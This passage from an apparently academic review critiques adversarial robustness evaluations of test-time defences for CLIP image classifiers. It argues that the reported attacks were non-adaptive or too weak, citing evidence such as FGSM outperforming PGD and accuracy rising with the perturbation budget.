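On Caltech101, TTC scores 7.1 points higher under the end-to-end attack than under ordinary PGD, and DOC scores 11.2 points higher. An attack designed for TTC should not be weaker than one that ignores it. Plain ensembling also scores higher on Caltech101 under the end-to-end attack than under DI. Kim and Um probably computed the adversarial images once, against SS-TPT, and used them to test every defence, which would explain these results. They describe the attack only for SS-TPT's pipeline, but they do not state which images the other defences received.

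If so, the attack is adaptive for SS-TPT only, and SS-TPT came out ahead despite this disadvantage. Its rivals faced a perturbation made for another system, so R-TPT's 66.2% and 18.9% are loose upper limits, and an attack aimed at R-TPT could lower them.

SS-TPT's own scores are upper limits too, and several settings suggest that a stronger attack would find more errors:

- Each step moves a pixel value by a quarter of the budget, so seven steps cover at most 1.75ε. The permitted range is 2ε wide, and a value that starts at one end cannot reach the other. Noisy gradients make this worse, since steps in opposite directions cancel.
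- The attack uses a single random start.
- Kim and Um do not list the augmentations for which they used BPDA. If these include crops or rotations, many gradients point at the wrong pixels.
- SS-TPT's stability score is the inverse of a divergence, so its derivative grows very large for stable views. A divergence of 0.001 gives a derivative 2,500 times as large as a divergence of 0.05. One view could drown out the rest of the gradient.

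An attacker could avoid the last problem by ignoring the weights in the backward pass, or by attacking plain averaging and testing the resulting images on SS-TPT. The computation required partly explains the limited testing. With weak copies included, the seven steps already take about 4,480 forward and backward passes through the image encoder per image, compared with 14 for ordinary PGD.

### Signs of a weak attack

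Croce and colleagues, building on an earlier checklist for evaluating defences, warn that if a single-step attack does more damage than a multi-step one, there is reason to doubt the attack before crediting the defence. This happens in the R-TPT results. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step of the full size ε. On Flowers102, undefended CLIP scored 4.8% under FGSM and 0.0% under seven PGD steps, so PGD is the stronger attack on plain CLIP. R-TPT scored 49.2% under FGSM and 51.9% under PGD. On DTD, R-TPT scored 32.5% under FGSM and 33.5% under PGD, while undefended CLIP scored 13.4% and 0.8%.

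The differences for R-TPT are small, but their direction is consistent with an attack on plain CLIP rather than on the defended model. Each extra PGD step fits the perturbation more closely to plain CLIP, so less of its effect remains after cropping.

Robust accuracy should also fall as the perturbation budget grows and reach zero once the attacker can change the image without limit. ATAC fails this check because its accuracy rose with the budget.

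If an attack that sees only the model's outputs beats one that uses its gradients, the gradients are misleading. Croce and colleagues recommend running two such attacks, RayS and the score-based Square attack, on the system with and without its test-time defence. They also suggest fixing the random seed to separate the effect of randomness from the effect of optimisation. For the defence with the contrastive loss, accuracy was 58.4% with random draws and 56.4% with a fixed seed. Both are below the undefended classifier's 59.4%, so the optimisation did not help.

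Malik and colleagues tested their drift gate with several attacks, including EOT-PGD, which averages gradients over random draws. Under EOT-PGD, the average of clean and robust accuracy for R-TPT combined with a gated counterattack fell from 73.2% to 70.6%. Clean accuracy does not depend on the attack, so robust accuracy must have fallen from 72.2% to about 67.1%. But their stated protocol is to compute attacks on plain CLIP, which makes no random draws, so the use of EOT-PGD does not show that they attacked the full defence. To test the defence, the attacker's gradients must also pass through the gate, the counterattack and R-TPT's views.
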